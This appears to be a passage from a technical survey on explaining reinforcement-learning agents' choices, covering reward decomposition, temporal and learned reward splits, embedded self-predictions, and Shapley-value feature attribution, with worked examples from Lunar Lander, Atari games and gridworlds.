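The idea of a minimal sufficient explanation comes from *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009). The paper covers planning, where a program is given the probability of every outcome and calculates the best policy instead of learning it. Each term in an explanation is a reward multiplied by the number of times the agent can expect to receive it. For example, a program that advises students on courses might recommend a pair of them because they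 lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times", as often as any other choice.

In a shorter account, *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies* by Khan, Poupart and Black, the value of an explanation E is:

V_E = Σ_{i∈E} nᵢrᵢ + Σ_{j∉E} nⱼr_min

Here rᵢ is a reward, nᵢ is the expected discounted number of times the agent receives it, and r_min is the lowest value that reward can take. The explanation is sufficient if V_E is greater than the Q-value of every other action.

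This is stricter than an MSX in two ways. First, the explanation must show that the chosen action is better than all the others at once. Erwig and colleagues point out that the best action may be better than different alternatives for unrelated reasons, and the explanation must include all those reasons. Second, the explanation must hold even if every term it leaves out takes its worst possible value.

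The first of the two imaginary cars shows the effect of assuming the worst about any reward the explanation leaves out. Swerving was worth 7.5 in progress and −0.3 in crashes, and driving straight on was worth 5.0 in total. If the lowest possible values are 0 for progress and −10 for crashes, swerving is worth 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 when the explanation cites only progress, and −0.3 + 0 = −0.3 when it cites only crashes. Neither exceeds 5.0, so the explanation needs both. The first half of an MSX needs only the 3.7 advantage in crashes, which outweighs the 1.5 lost in progress. Juozapaitis and colleagues see no reason to assume the worst, because the agent has predicted a value for every component and those predictions determine its preference.

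Even under the stricter rule, explanations were short. The course adviser had four possible terms, and its explanations needed one term in 134 starting states and two in the other 48. They needed two mostly when the choice was close. On average, the second-best action was worth 81 per cent of the best in the two-term states, compared with 46 per cent in the one-term states. In a system that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands, explanations used between two and six of 19 terms.

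Erwig and colleagues object that the method treats each state as its own reward component, which limits it to small problems. That is true of the basic version, but Khan and colleagues also gave a version that needs only one term for each value of each reward. With the policy already calculated, this version explained the course adviser's recommendations in about a second, for a problem with 117.4 million states. Students who tried the adviser kept asking why its choice was better than the one they preferred, so Khan and colleagues extended the system to show the same terms for both actions, which is close to what an RDX does.

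### What the method revealed in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried both kinds of explanation on Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the agent must land a rocket on a pad. At each step, the agent can fire one of three engines or do nothing. It observes eight values, according to the documentation for Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*: the rocket's two coordinates, two velocities, angle and angular velocity, and whether each leg is touching the ground.

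They split the reward into eight components. One is a penalty of 100 for crashing, and another is a reward of 100 for landing safely. Two more penalize fuel use by the main and side engines. The other four are shaping rewards, which designers add to guide a learning agent towards a goal it would seldom reach by chance. These reward the agent for staying upright, touching the ground with its legs, getting closer to the pad and moving slowly.

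The agents trained with drDQN and deep drSARSA learned to land consistently. Juozapaitis and colleagues expected an agent close to the ground to choose its actions mainly to avoid crashing. But when they examined why it fired the main engine instead of doing nothing, the MSX consisted mostly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The rewards for landing and crashing had almost no influence on this decision or on most others. They warn that this matters because the designer ultimately wants the agent to land, not to collect shaping rewards.

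This result doesn't show that the agent is indifferent to crashing. If the agent can do nothing for one step and still land safely, the landing reward is almost the same for both actions and nearly cancels out of the difference, however much the agent would lose by crashing. The result also doesn't show what an agent trained without the shaping rewards would do.

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, describe a moment in the same game when landing did matter. The rocket was falling fast and rotating clockwise. Their agent preferred the main engine to the left engine, which would have made the rocket spin faster, and the MSX contained only the landing component. When they compared the main engine with doing nothing, the MSX contained only the velocity component.

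Their agent does not simply add its components. It predicts several features of the future, such as changes in velocity and whether it will land, and a second network combines these into a Q-value in a non-linear way. The differences in features therefore don't add up to the difference in Q-values. To get contributions that do, Lin and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method for explaining neural networks. It moves in a straight line from the predictions for action b, x_b, to those for action a, x_a, and averages the slope of the combining function C for each feature along the way:

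gᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂xᵢ ( x_b + t(x_a − x_b) ) dt

Feature i contributes gᵢ times the difference in its value between the two actions. For example, if C multiplies two features, and their values are 1 and 2 for action b and 3 and 4 for action a, the Q-values are 2 for b and 12 for a. The average slopes are 3 and 2, and both features differ by 2, so the contributions are 6 and 4. These add up to the full Q-value difference of 10, and the MSX can use them in place of the Δ_c.

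The HRA agent in the study by Juozapaitis and colleagues never learned to land. It flew out of the frame or toppled over and crashed. Just before one crash, it did nothing when it could have fired the main engine, and the RDX showed that it chose this to avoid penalties for fuel, speed and instability. This explanation is correct, because the agent did choose by the Q-values that the RDX compares. But as in Cliffworld, HRA's Q-values are inaccurate estimates of future reward, because they don't all describe the same policy.

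The HRA agent also had large positive values for components that can only be negative, such as the speed penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, a common method for adjusting a network's weights that adapts its step sizes during training. Early in training, Adam could push these values slightly above zero. The positive values then entered the targets for later updates, and the error grew. It would have gone unnoticed without separate components, because a total that mixes rewards and penalties can have either sign.

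MacGlashan and colleagues later found the same symptom in an agent that does not use HRA. After it had learned to land, its predicted values for the crash penalty kept drifting above and below zero. They prevented this by capping the training targets at zero and penalising positive predictions. The agent's performance didn't change, so the errors had made its explanations wrong without harming its behaviour.

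Case studies like these show that component values can reveal faults that can't be seen in a single Q-value. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose which states to present and already knew the game and the algorithms well. They also don't show that the explanation of an ordinary state is accurate. Juozapaitis and colleagues could check the components against exact values in Cliffworld, but Lunar Lander has far too many states for such a check.

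Comparing the predictions with the rewards the agent later receives gives a partial check of their accuracy. When MacGlashan and colleagues did this, most components matched well, but the landing prediction stayed flat at the end of the episode while the true value rose. The simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations don't change in the meantime, so they don't show how soon the reward will come. The researchers trained a new predictor that also took the time since the rocket stopped moving as an input. Over the last 25 steps of successful landings, its typical error was 1.05, compared with 5.61 without that input.

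### Agents with continuous actions

When the action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, an agent cannot compare the Q-values of all its actions as a DQN does. Actor-critic agents instead use two kinds of network. The actor chooses an action, and the critic estimates its Q-value. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimates.

MacGlashan and colleagues showed how to split the critic's estimate by reward component. The critic gets one output per component, each output learns from its own reward, and the actor improves the weighted sum. They applied this to soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm that also pays the agent a bonus for entropy, which is the randomness of its policy. The bonus keeps the agent from settling on one behaviour too early. Their version, SAC-D, treats it as an extra component:

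r_{m+1} = −γβ log π(a′|s′)

Here m is the number of ordinary components, π(a′|s′) is the policy's probability density for the next action, and β sets the size of the bonus. The paper omits the minus sign from this formula but includes it in the target for ordinary SAC, and without it the agent would be penalised for randomness. An RDX for such an agent has one more entry, which shows how much of the preference comes from the chance to act randomly later. The other components also describe the random policy, although MacGlashan and colleagues switched the randomness off when they evaluated their agents, a mismatch similar to the one that affects drSARSA.

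SAC-D, the decomposed agent, includes two training changes meant to bring its performance up to that of ordinary SAC. The first changes how it combines estimates from two critics. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to counteract overestimation. Suppose one critic predicts 5 and 1 for two components, a total of 6, and the other predicts 3 and 4, a total of 7. Taking the lower value for each component gives 3 + 1 = 4, less than either critic's total. SAC-D instead uses all the component values from the critic with the lower total, here 5 and 1.

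The second change deals with conflicts between components that share a network, where an update that improves one component's prediction can make another's worse. A method called CAGrad reweights the updates so that the component that benefits least improves as much as possible. MacGlashan and colleagues tested SAC-D with and without CAGrad.

Over the eight control tasks, SAC-D with CAGrad scored slightly higher than ordinary SAC, though its results varied more. It was clearly better on one task, where a two-legged robot walks over obstacles. Without CAGrad, SAC-D did much worse than SAC on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot. Episodes there seldom end early, so the critic was trained on few examples of an ending and made large errors on them. The gap was much smaller in a version of the task where episodes never ended early.

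CAGrad makes training much slower. On the two-legged robot, ordinary SAC completed 174 training steps per second, SAC-D 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad only 26. *CrystalBox*, by Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, estimates the separate returns after training, so the agent's training doesn't have to change. It works for both discrete and continuous actions.

### How much each component influences an action

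An RDX needs a particular alternative, and an agent that chooses a steering angle has infinitely many. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure how much the agent's action would change without a given component. Ideally, they would train a second agent without that component and compare the two. Since this would take too long, they calculate only the first small step that the actor would take towards a better action, with and without the component:

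Iᵢ = η ‖ ∇ₐQ(s,ā) − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ(s,ā) ‖

The action ā is the one the agent chose, Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, η is the step size, and ∇ₐ is the slope of the Q-value as the action changes. Since Q and Q₋ᵢ differ only by component i, the formula simplifies to η|wᵢ| ‖∇ₐQᵢ(s,ā)‖, where wᵢ is the component's weight. Influence therefore measures how steeply a component's own value changes when the agent slightly alters its action. A component that adds the same large amount whatever the agent does has no influence, like the nearby finish line in the earlier driving example.

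To compare components, MacGlashan and colleagues divide each component's influence by the sum of all the influences. Suppose that at a car's chosen steering angle, turning further right changes the value for crashes at a rate of +4, progress at −3 and comfort at −1. The slopes sum to zero, as they should at the best angle, and the shares are 50, 37.5 and 12.5 per cent. Unlike an RDX, these shares don't show that turning further right would improve the value for crashes but worsen those for progress and comfort. They also describe only small changes of angle, so they can't explain why the car passed a barrier on the left rather than the right.

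In Lunar Lander, averaged over ten training runs, the crash penalty's influence started high and then fell. The shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout. This agrees with what Juozapaitis and colleagues saw in a different agent with a different measure. However, influence also concerns a single action, so it too could understate the importance of landing.

Early in the two-legged robot's training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot tended to stand still. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that the penalty was discouraging it from exploring, so they cut the penalty's weight to 0.01 at the start and raised it to nearly 1 over a million training steps. In ten runs, robots trained this way made significantly more forward progress during the first 200,000 steps than robots trained with a constant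 weight. This is stronger evidence than a case study, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and got the effect they predicted. But it doesn't show that they needed the influence measure to find the cause, since a designer who watched the robot stand still might have guessed it.

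## Where the reward components come from

A reward can be divided into components in many ways that give the same total. Because the total is the same, the agent behaves the same way, but the choice of components changes how its behaviour is explained.

### The same choice under different labels

Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry and its next action ends the episode. Overtaking earns 8 for speed and −3 for safety, while staying behind earns 3 for speed and 0 for safety. The car overtakes, and the RDX is +5 for speed and −3 for safety. The car seems to have accepted some danger to go faster.

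Suppose 4 of the 8 points for speed were a bonus for getting clear of the lorry. The designer could equally have counted this bonus towards safety, since driving close behind a lorry is dangerous.

| | Speed | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake, bonus counted as speed | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| Overtake, bonus counted as safety | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Stay behind | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Difference, bonus counted as speed | +5 | −3 | +2 |
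| Difference, bonus counted as safety | +1 | +1 | +2 |

With the new label, overtaking is better on both reward components, so there is no longer a trade-off. The car's choice and its total reward haven't changed. Both explanations are correct because each accurately reports the rewards under its own labels.

The same thing can happen over many steps. If a designer moves an amount f(s,a) of reward from one component to another, the first component's Q-value falls by F(s,a) and the second's rises by the same amount, where F(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of all the amounts moved. The first component's entry in the RDX then falls by F(s,a) − F(s,b), and the second's rises by the same amount. The designer could choose f to produce any two differences that add up to +2.

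The number of components also affects the explanation. If the designer split the +5 for speed into two components of +2.5, neither alone would outweigh the −3, so the MSX would list two advantages instead of one. A user therefore needs to know what each component covers as well as its value.

### Terms written by the designer

Most studies use the terms that the designer wrote into the reward. The designer chose these terms for a reason, and the code shows what each one covers. Sometimes the terms can be recovered from the total reward. For example, in the version of Gopher used in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the agent earns 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole, so a reward of 0.95 means it did both.

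Lu and colleagues wrote new reward terms for their two robots to match properties people can see. For the grasping arm, the shape reward is 1 for a cube and 0 for a bowl, and the colour reward runs from 0 to 1 according to the object's place in the rainbow. Each component has its own Q-map, a grid with one Q-value for every pixel in the image. The arm adds the two maps and reaches for the pixel with the highest sum.

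A reward component's label can easily mislead, as in the flying robot example. The robot earns 1 for landing on a flat spot and another 1 if the spot is "also coloured", meaning not grey. If "also" means that only flat spots can earn the second reward, landing on a flat red spot earns 1 more for flatness and 1 more for colour than landing on a sloping red spot, even though both spots are red.

To turn the numbers into sentences, Lu and colleagues compare the chosen pixel with the best pixel on each separate map. A template then names the component that contributed most, or states that the robot chose one object over another because of its colour and not its shape. They also gave the values to ChatGPT so that users could ask questions. In their printed example, the three candidates are:

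| Pixel | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected (blue cube) | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| A (blue cube) | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| B (red cube) | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

ChatGPT answered that the robot preferred the selected cube to B for its colour, although B had a higher shape value. This matches the numbers, but both objects are cubes and would earn the same shape reward. The gap in shape values must come from something else, such as estimation error or a different chance of a successful grasp. A user who took the answer literally would look for a difference in shape that isn't there.

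The prompt also contained two wrong differences. It gave the selected cube's shape difference from A as −0.09 instead of +0.09, which would make it worse than A on both counts. It gave the shape difference from B as −0.279 instead of −0.229. A program could catch such mistakes by checking that the differences add up to the difference in total Q-value. Lu and colleagues showed examples of these sentences but did not measure how often they are correct.

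### Reward code split by a language model

Reward code often returns only the sum of its terms. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model GPT-4.1 to rewrite the code so that it returns each component with a short name. If the new code fails to run, a second copy of the model suggests a correction and the first tries again.

They tested the system on a simulated plant with four connected water tanks. The agent controls two pumps and tries to keep the water in the two lower tanks at target levels. Its reward is:

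r = −[ 100(h₁ − h₁*)² + 100(h₂ − h₂*)² + ‖u − u_prev‖² ]

Here h₁ and h₂ are the water levels, h₁* and h₂* are their targets, and u and u_prev are the current and previous pump settings, all rescaled to a common range. The three components are the error in each tank's water level and a penalty for changing the pump settings abruptly. In one case, the explanation was that the agent incurred a higher pump penalty for a short time to bring the second tank quickly to its target.

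The agent learned only from the total reward, so Kim and colleagues estimate the components by simulating what happens after the action and applying the rewritten code at each step. This avoids retraining the agent but requires a simulator. The simulation also shows what is likely to happen, which may differ from what the agent's own value estimates predict.

Kim and colleagues did not report an error rate for splitting rewards. Their 97.5 per cent accuracy is for choosing the right kind of explanation for a user's question, and they counted coding failures only when the model was writing alternative control policies. The water-tank reward is easy to split because its formula is already a sum of three terms. There would be no obvious way to split a reward that multiplied speed by a safety score.

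Checking that the components sum to the original reward would reveal arithmetic errors but not a misleading label, since both versions of the lorry example add up correctly.

### Components learned from the total

If the terms of the reward are unknown, an agent can try to learn a split from the total reward. This is difficult because most splits that add up to the total are useless. With two components, for example, each could get half the reward, or one could get all of it and the other none.

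Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, used a network that predicts the probability of each possible return as well as the average. The network predicts a separate distribution for each reward component, or channel, and combines these into a distribution for the total. For example, if two channels are each equally likely to return 0 or 1, the total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. This calculation assumes the channels are independent, which they usually aren't, but the chann​els' averages still sum to the average total.

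Training compares only the combined distribution with the rewards the agent receives. An extra training term is meant to prevent useless splits. It takes the action with the highest predicted return in each channel and pushes the network to predict different total returns for those actions. Two equal halves would always have the same best action, so the term penalizes that split.

On six Atari games, agents with two or three channels learned faster than Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN. In Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine, one channel supplied most of the reward when the submarine surfaced with rescued divers and took on oxygen, and the other supplied most of it when the submarine shot sharks. An agent that followed only the shark channel soon ran out of oxygen.

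This split is sensible, but it has drawbacks as an explanation. People have to choose the number of channels and work out what each one means. The extra training term also favours channels whose best actions differ, so the explanations may show more conflict between goals than explanations based on the designer's own reward terms would.

A year later, Lin, Yang and colleagues, in *RD2*, based the split on which state features each component needs. Their test case is a grid where the agent earns 2 for reaching a treasure and −2 for bumping into a monster. A good split should use as few features as possible, and no component's features should all be included in another's. The second rule excludes the obvious bad splits:

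| Split of the total reward r | Features the first part needs | Features the second part needs |
|---|---|---|
| r/2 and r/2 | all | all |
| r and 0 | all | none |
| r + f and −f, where f depends on the agent's position | all | agent |
| monster reward and treasure reward | agent, monster | agent, treasure |

Only the last split passes. In practice, RD2 gives each component a mask that can hide parts of the state. It trains the masks and reward predictions together using three loss terms, which make the predictions add up to the total reward, shrink the masks, and keep the masks different from each other.

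On the grid, RD2 recovered both rewards from the total alone. When the agent reached the treasure and hit the monster in the same step, the total was 0, but RD2 predicted 1.92 for the treasure and −1.84 for the monster. In the Atari game Up'n Down, it separated the reward for hitting a flag from the reward for jumping on a car. Agents that used the learned components needed less experience than Rainbow or the 2019 method.

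RD2's rules still allow some reward to be moved between components. Both components need the agent's position, so moving an amount that depends only on position from one to the other doesn't change which features each requires. The same is true of an amount that depends only on the action. Under these rules, a fixed bonus for overtaking could therefore be assigned to either speed or safety.

Results from *Causal State Distillation* suggest that this matters. The paper tests R-Mask, which also learns masks and components from the total reward, on the same kind of grid. For a move that earned nothing, R-Mask predicted 0.28 for the treasure and −0.262 for the monster. These errors nearly cancel, so the total was almost right even though both components were wrong. The other moves showed a similar shift. If an agent learned component Q-values from these predictions, the errors would add up over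 the episode. With little discounting, an action that made the episode ten steps longer would seem to gain about 2.8 in treasure and lose about 2.6 to the monster, and both errors are larger than the real rewards.

The labels also need checking. In the Gopher example, where the agent moved left without firing, R-Mask learned the two components without names, and the researchers checked afterwards which one corresponded to the gopher.

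They also tested whether the unmasked parts of the screen were enough to reproduce the agent's choices. R-Mask includes one training term that keeps the masks small and another that keeps them distinct, and the researchers ran the test with and without these terms:

| Game | Same action, with both terms | Same action, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 84.6% | 79.9% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 65.8% | 88.2% |

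In Ms. Pac-Man, the parts of the state that R-Mask highlighted were not enough to reproduce about a third of the agent's choices. Removing the two terms helped, but the masks then left more than 90 per cent of the state visible, so they explained little. The rewards in this game are hard to separate because they depend on one another. For instance, ghosts are worth points only after Pac-Man has eaten an energy pill.

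### Splitting by time

A Q-value can also be divided according to when the agent expects each reward. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, call this Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD). For each action, the network predicts the next N rewards separately and everything later as one remainder:

qᵢ(s,a) = E[ γⁱ rᵢ ] for i = 0, …, N−1

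q_N(s,a) = E[ Σ_{i≥N} γⁱ rᵢ ]

The N + 1 predictions add up to the ordinary Q-value, again because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

In their example, a drone can fly up to a chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, going up is worth 3.26 and going down 3.52. The separate predictions are:

| Path | Now | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
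|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Both paths give 4 points in total, and the drone goes down because it reaches the coins sooner than the chest. Splitting the reward by type would show that one path leads to coins and the other to a chest, but not that the drone chooses between them based on the delay.

Training uses the fact that a reward two steps away now will be one step away after the next move. The target for each prediction therefore comes from the preceding entry in the next state's list:

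y₀ = r

yᵢ = γ qᵢ₋₁(s′,a⁺) for i = 1, …, N−1

y_N = γ [ q_{N−1}(s′,a⁺) + q_N(s′,a⁺) ]

As in drQ, a⁺ is the next action with the highest total, so all the predictions describe one policy. Towers and colleagues found that training only the sum did not produce correct separate predictions. The designer can look further ahead without adding outputs by grouping the steps, for instance predicting 30 rewards as six blocks of five.

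An engineer can add TRD to an existing DQN agent by training a new network with the old agent as its teacher. The new network first learns from the teacher's stored experience for a million steps, then plays for another four million. An extra training term discourages it from departing from the teacher's choices. Each run took about seven hours on one graphics card, and the new agents trained about 10 per cent more slowly than ordinary DQN agents. In one training run per game, with N = 25, the final scores were:

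| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Retraining did not hurt performance, but the explanations describe the retrained agent. It can earn a similar score to the original while choosing different actions, so the explanations apply to the original only as far as the two agree. Towers and colleagues found that the retrained agents' Q-values were close to the originals' on average, which is reassuring but doesn't show that they agree in any particular state.

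An explanation can also show the difference between two actions step by step. In Seaquest, firing brought a reward slightly sooner than doing nothing, and once both rewards had arrived, the predictions were almost the same. The agent would probably fire a moment later anyway, so its choice affected only when it was rewarded.

Splitting the reward by time leaves less room for relabelling, because the environment determines when each reward arrives, but it doesn't show what the reward is for. In the water-tank example, Kim and colleagues showed both the timing and the purpose of the rewards by plotting each component over time.

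### Tasks with a single sparse reward

Some tasks give a reward only for winning, at the end. Splitting the reward by type then produces one component, equal to the whole Q-value, so the RDX is just the difference between two Q-values. Learning a split doesn't help either, because there are no separate sources of reward to find. *Causal State Distillation* lists this as an unsolved problem for its method.

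A time split shows when the agent expects to win. If a win gives a reward of 1, removing the discount from each step's value gives the agent's estimated probability of winning at that step. If the win is more than N steps away, the whole value falls into the remainder and the split shows almost nothing. The designer could add shaping rewards, but the agent would then learn to pursue those too, as in Lunar Lander.

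Lin and colleagues, whose Lunar Lander agent combined its predictions non-linearly, explain the choice through quantities other than reward. They call their design an embedded self-prediction (ESP) model. The designer lists quantities that people understand, such as damage to a base, and the network predicts the discounted sum of each after every action. A second network, C, turns these predictions into a Q-value:

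Q(s,a) = C( Q₁(s,a), …, Qₙ(s,a) )

The predictions are trained on the quantities the agent observes, and C is trained on the reward. Every prediction assumes the agent follows its greedy policy. Ordinary reward decomposition is the special case where the quantities are the reward components and C adds them up.

Because C need not be a sum, the method uses integrated gradients to calculate each prediction's contribution, as in the Lunar Lander example. Following a straight line from the rejected action's predictions to the chosen action's is also a choice. In the earlier example, C was the product of two quantities, which rose from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4. The straight line divides the resulting increase of 10 in C into contributions of 6 from the first quantity and 4 from the second. Changing the first quantity before the second would give 4 and 6, and the reverse order would give 8 and 2.

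Lin and colleagues tested ESP on Tug of War, a game they built in StarCraft II. Two players buy buildings that produce soldiers in two lanes, and the first to destroy an enemy base wins. The reward depends only on who wins. One version of the agent predicted 17 quantities: the damage to each of the four bases by each of three types of unit, which base would end up weakest, and whether the game would reach its time limit. In ten training runs, it consistently learned to win almost every game against its training opponent. A DQN with the same 17-number bottleneck that wasn't trained to predict these quantities failed to learn, so the predictions helped the agent learn as well as helping people understand its choices.

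In one state, the agent bought soldiers for the top lane instead of the bottom one. According to the explanation, the reason was enemy units called Immortals. The agent expected them to do 80 per cent damage to its top base if it spent everything on the bottom lane, and almost none if it defended the top.

Another explanation exposed a mistake by the agent, which barely defended its bottom base and lost to an opponent it had not trained against. The agent had predicted that a stronger defence would help, but gave more weight to the damage it expected to do later in the top lane. Lin and colleagues found that it had probably never lost to such an attack in training, and suggested training it against more varied opponents.

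The agent also has to learn how much each quantity is worth, and it can get this wrong. In Cart Pole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track. Near the right edge of the track, the agent pushed the cart left, and the explanation attributed this to the edge. The agent had not learned how much the left edge mattered. In the mirror-image state there, it pushed the cart further left, towards the edge, and the explanation attributed this to the angle of the pole.

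## Dividing a Q-value among state features with Shapley values

When several quantities jointly produce a result, the credit each one gets can depend on the order in which they change. In the earlier example of a product that rises by 10, the first quantity gets either 4 or 8. Its Shapley value is 6, the average over both orders. Integrated gradients also gave 6, though the two methods don't always agree.

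### Players, payoffs and orders

Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for games in which players cooperate and must share what they earn. A game consists of a set of players, F, and a characteristic function, v, which gives the payoff v(C) that any group of players C could obtain without the others. If the players join one at a time, each player's marginal contribution is the change in the payoff when that player joins. A player's Shapley value is the average of that player's marginal contributions over all possible joining orders.

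Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament with 100 seats. Parties A and B have 49 each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a majority to pass. The payoff is 1 if the vote passes and 0 if it fails. No party has a majority alone, but any two do, so the party that joins second always turns a losing group into a winning one. Each party comes second in two of the six possible joining orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, which means C has as much power as A or B despite having only 2 seats.

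Many orders put the same group ahead of player i, so the usual formula runs over groups instead of orders:

φᵢ(v) = Σ_{C ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of players, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. With two players, both fractions are ½.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

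| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The values add up to v(F) − v(∅), the payoff with all players minus the payoff with none. |
| Linearity | If a game's payoff is αu + βv, each player's value is α times the value in game u plus β times the value in game v. |
| Symmetry | Two players who would add the same amount to every group get the same value. |
| Nullity | A player who adds nothing to any group gets zero. |

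The first three are enough to determine the rule, and nullity follows from them.

### A Q-value as the payoff

To explain a Q-value, researchers treat the state features as the players and Q(s,a) as the payoff. The characteristic function v(C) is the Q-value an observer would expect for action a if they knew only the features in C. This is Q(s,a) when the observer knows every feature, and the average Q-value of a over the states the agent visits when the observer knows none. By the efficiency axiom, the features' Shapley values therefore add up to the difference between Q(s,a) and this average.

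Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, work through a small example called Gridworld-A. The agent moves among four cells, and its two features are its coordinates, x and y. Every action costs 1, reaching the goal pays 10, and there is no discounting. From the top row the agent reaches the goal by going north once, and from the bottom row by going north twice. The Q-values for going north are:

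| | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| y = 2 | 9 (state 3) | 9 (state 4) |
| y = 1 | 8 (state 1) | 8 (state 2) |

The agent is equally likely to be in any of the four cells. For state 1, the characteristic function is:

| What the observer knows | Possible states | Expected Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8.5 |
| x = 1 | 1, 3 | 8.5 |
| y = 1 | 1, 2 | 8 |
| x = 1 and y = 1 | 1 | 8 |

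Learning y lowers the expected Q-value by 0.5, whether the observer learns it before or after x. Learning x never changes it:

φ_y = ½ (8 − 8.5) + ½ (8 − 8.5) = −0.5

φ_x = ½ (8.5 − 8.5) + ½ (8 − 8) = 0

The two values add up to 8 − 8.5, as efficiency requires. The −0.5 means only that the bottom row is further from the goal than the average cell. North is the best action in all four cells, though a user could easily read the −0.5 as a reason against it. Beechey and colleagues point out that the agent would go north and collect 8 from state 1 even if it couldn't observe y. They therefore explain behaviour and outcomes separately from Q-values.

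The choice of v(∅) also matters. In game theory, a game without players usually pays nothing, and some researchers carry this over by setting v(∅) to 0. In Gridworld-A, that would give:

φ_x = ½ (8.5 − 0) + ½ (8 − 8) = 4.25

φ_y = ½ (8 − 0) + ½ (8 − 8.5) = 3.75

The values now add up to the full Q-value of 8, but x gets more credit than y, even though the Q-value of going north doesn't depend on x. Starting from the average avoids this.

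### Two ways not to know a feature

In Gridworld-A, x gives no information about y. But state features are usually related, and when they are, there are two ways to average over the unknown ones. Here s_C denotes the known features, S is a random state the agent visits, and S_rest is that state's values of the unknown features.

Conditional removal: v(C) = E[ Q(S,a) | S_C = s_C ]

Marginal removal: v(C) = E[ Q((s_C, S_rest), a) ]

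Conditional removal averages only over states that match the known features. Marginal removal keeps the known features fixed and fills in the rest from any visited state, even if the combination makes no sense.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with the function f(X₁, X₂) = X₁. Both features are 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and they are always equal. One can think of a car with two speedometers that always agree, whose network reads only the first. When both features are 1, the expected outputs are:

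| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| none | ½ | ½ |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 1 | ½ |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional removal, an observer who sees the second speedometer can infer the reading on the first, so X₁ and X₂ each get ¼. With marginal removal, X₁ gets ½ and X₂ gets 0.

Conditional removal can give credit to X₂, which f ignores, without violating the nullity axiom. The axiom applies to the characteristic function rather than to f, and adding X₂ when nothing else is known changes the characteristic function from ½ to 1. The proof that Shapley values are unique therefore can't settle which kind of removal to use. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the choice of characteristic function is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

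Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal removal because a program's inputs are distinct from the things in the world they describe. Someone can change one input without changing the others, and an explanation of the program should show what that would do. If the first speedometer broke, the car's Q-values would be wrong, and only marginal removal would have shown that they depended entirely on that speedometer.

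Marginal removal can evaluate the network on impossible states. Finding the marginal value of X₂ above, for example, requires evaluating f when the speedometers disagree. In Lunar Lander, marginal removal might combine a high altitude with a leg sensor reading that indicates ground contact. The agent never encountered such a state in training, so its Q-value there may not be sensible, but that Q-value still affects the explanation. Conditional removal avoids this problem, but it requires estimating how the unknown features are distributed given the known ones, which is hard when there are many features.

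Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that marginal removal is true to the model and conditional removal is true to the data, so each suits a different purpose. In one test, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan, then set each applicant's features to their averages one by one, starting with the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked features by marginal rather than conditional Shapley values. This was certain to happen because their model was linear, and in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly how much the output falls when that feature is set to its average.

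In their second, more informative test, they simulated patients' responses to a drug using real measurements of 1,000 genes, 40 of which affected the response. They trained a model that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group, and ranked the genes by Shapley value. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes that the model hadn't picked but that were correlated with ones it had. But an engineer who wants to know what a trained agent's network responds to is in the position of the loan applicant rather than the biologist, and Chen and colleagues recommend marginal removal for most such cases.

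### What SHAP computes

Most people who use Shapley values for machine learning use the software package SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines SHAP values by conditional removal. Because these values are hard to compute, the paper approximates them by assuming that the features are independent, which amounts to marginal removal. Janzing and colleagues think marginal removal is the right definition, so they warn against "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional values more accurately.

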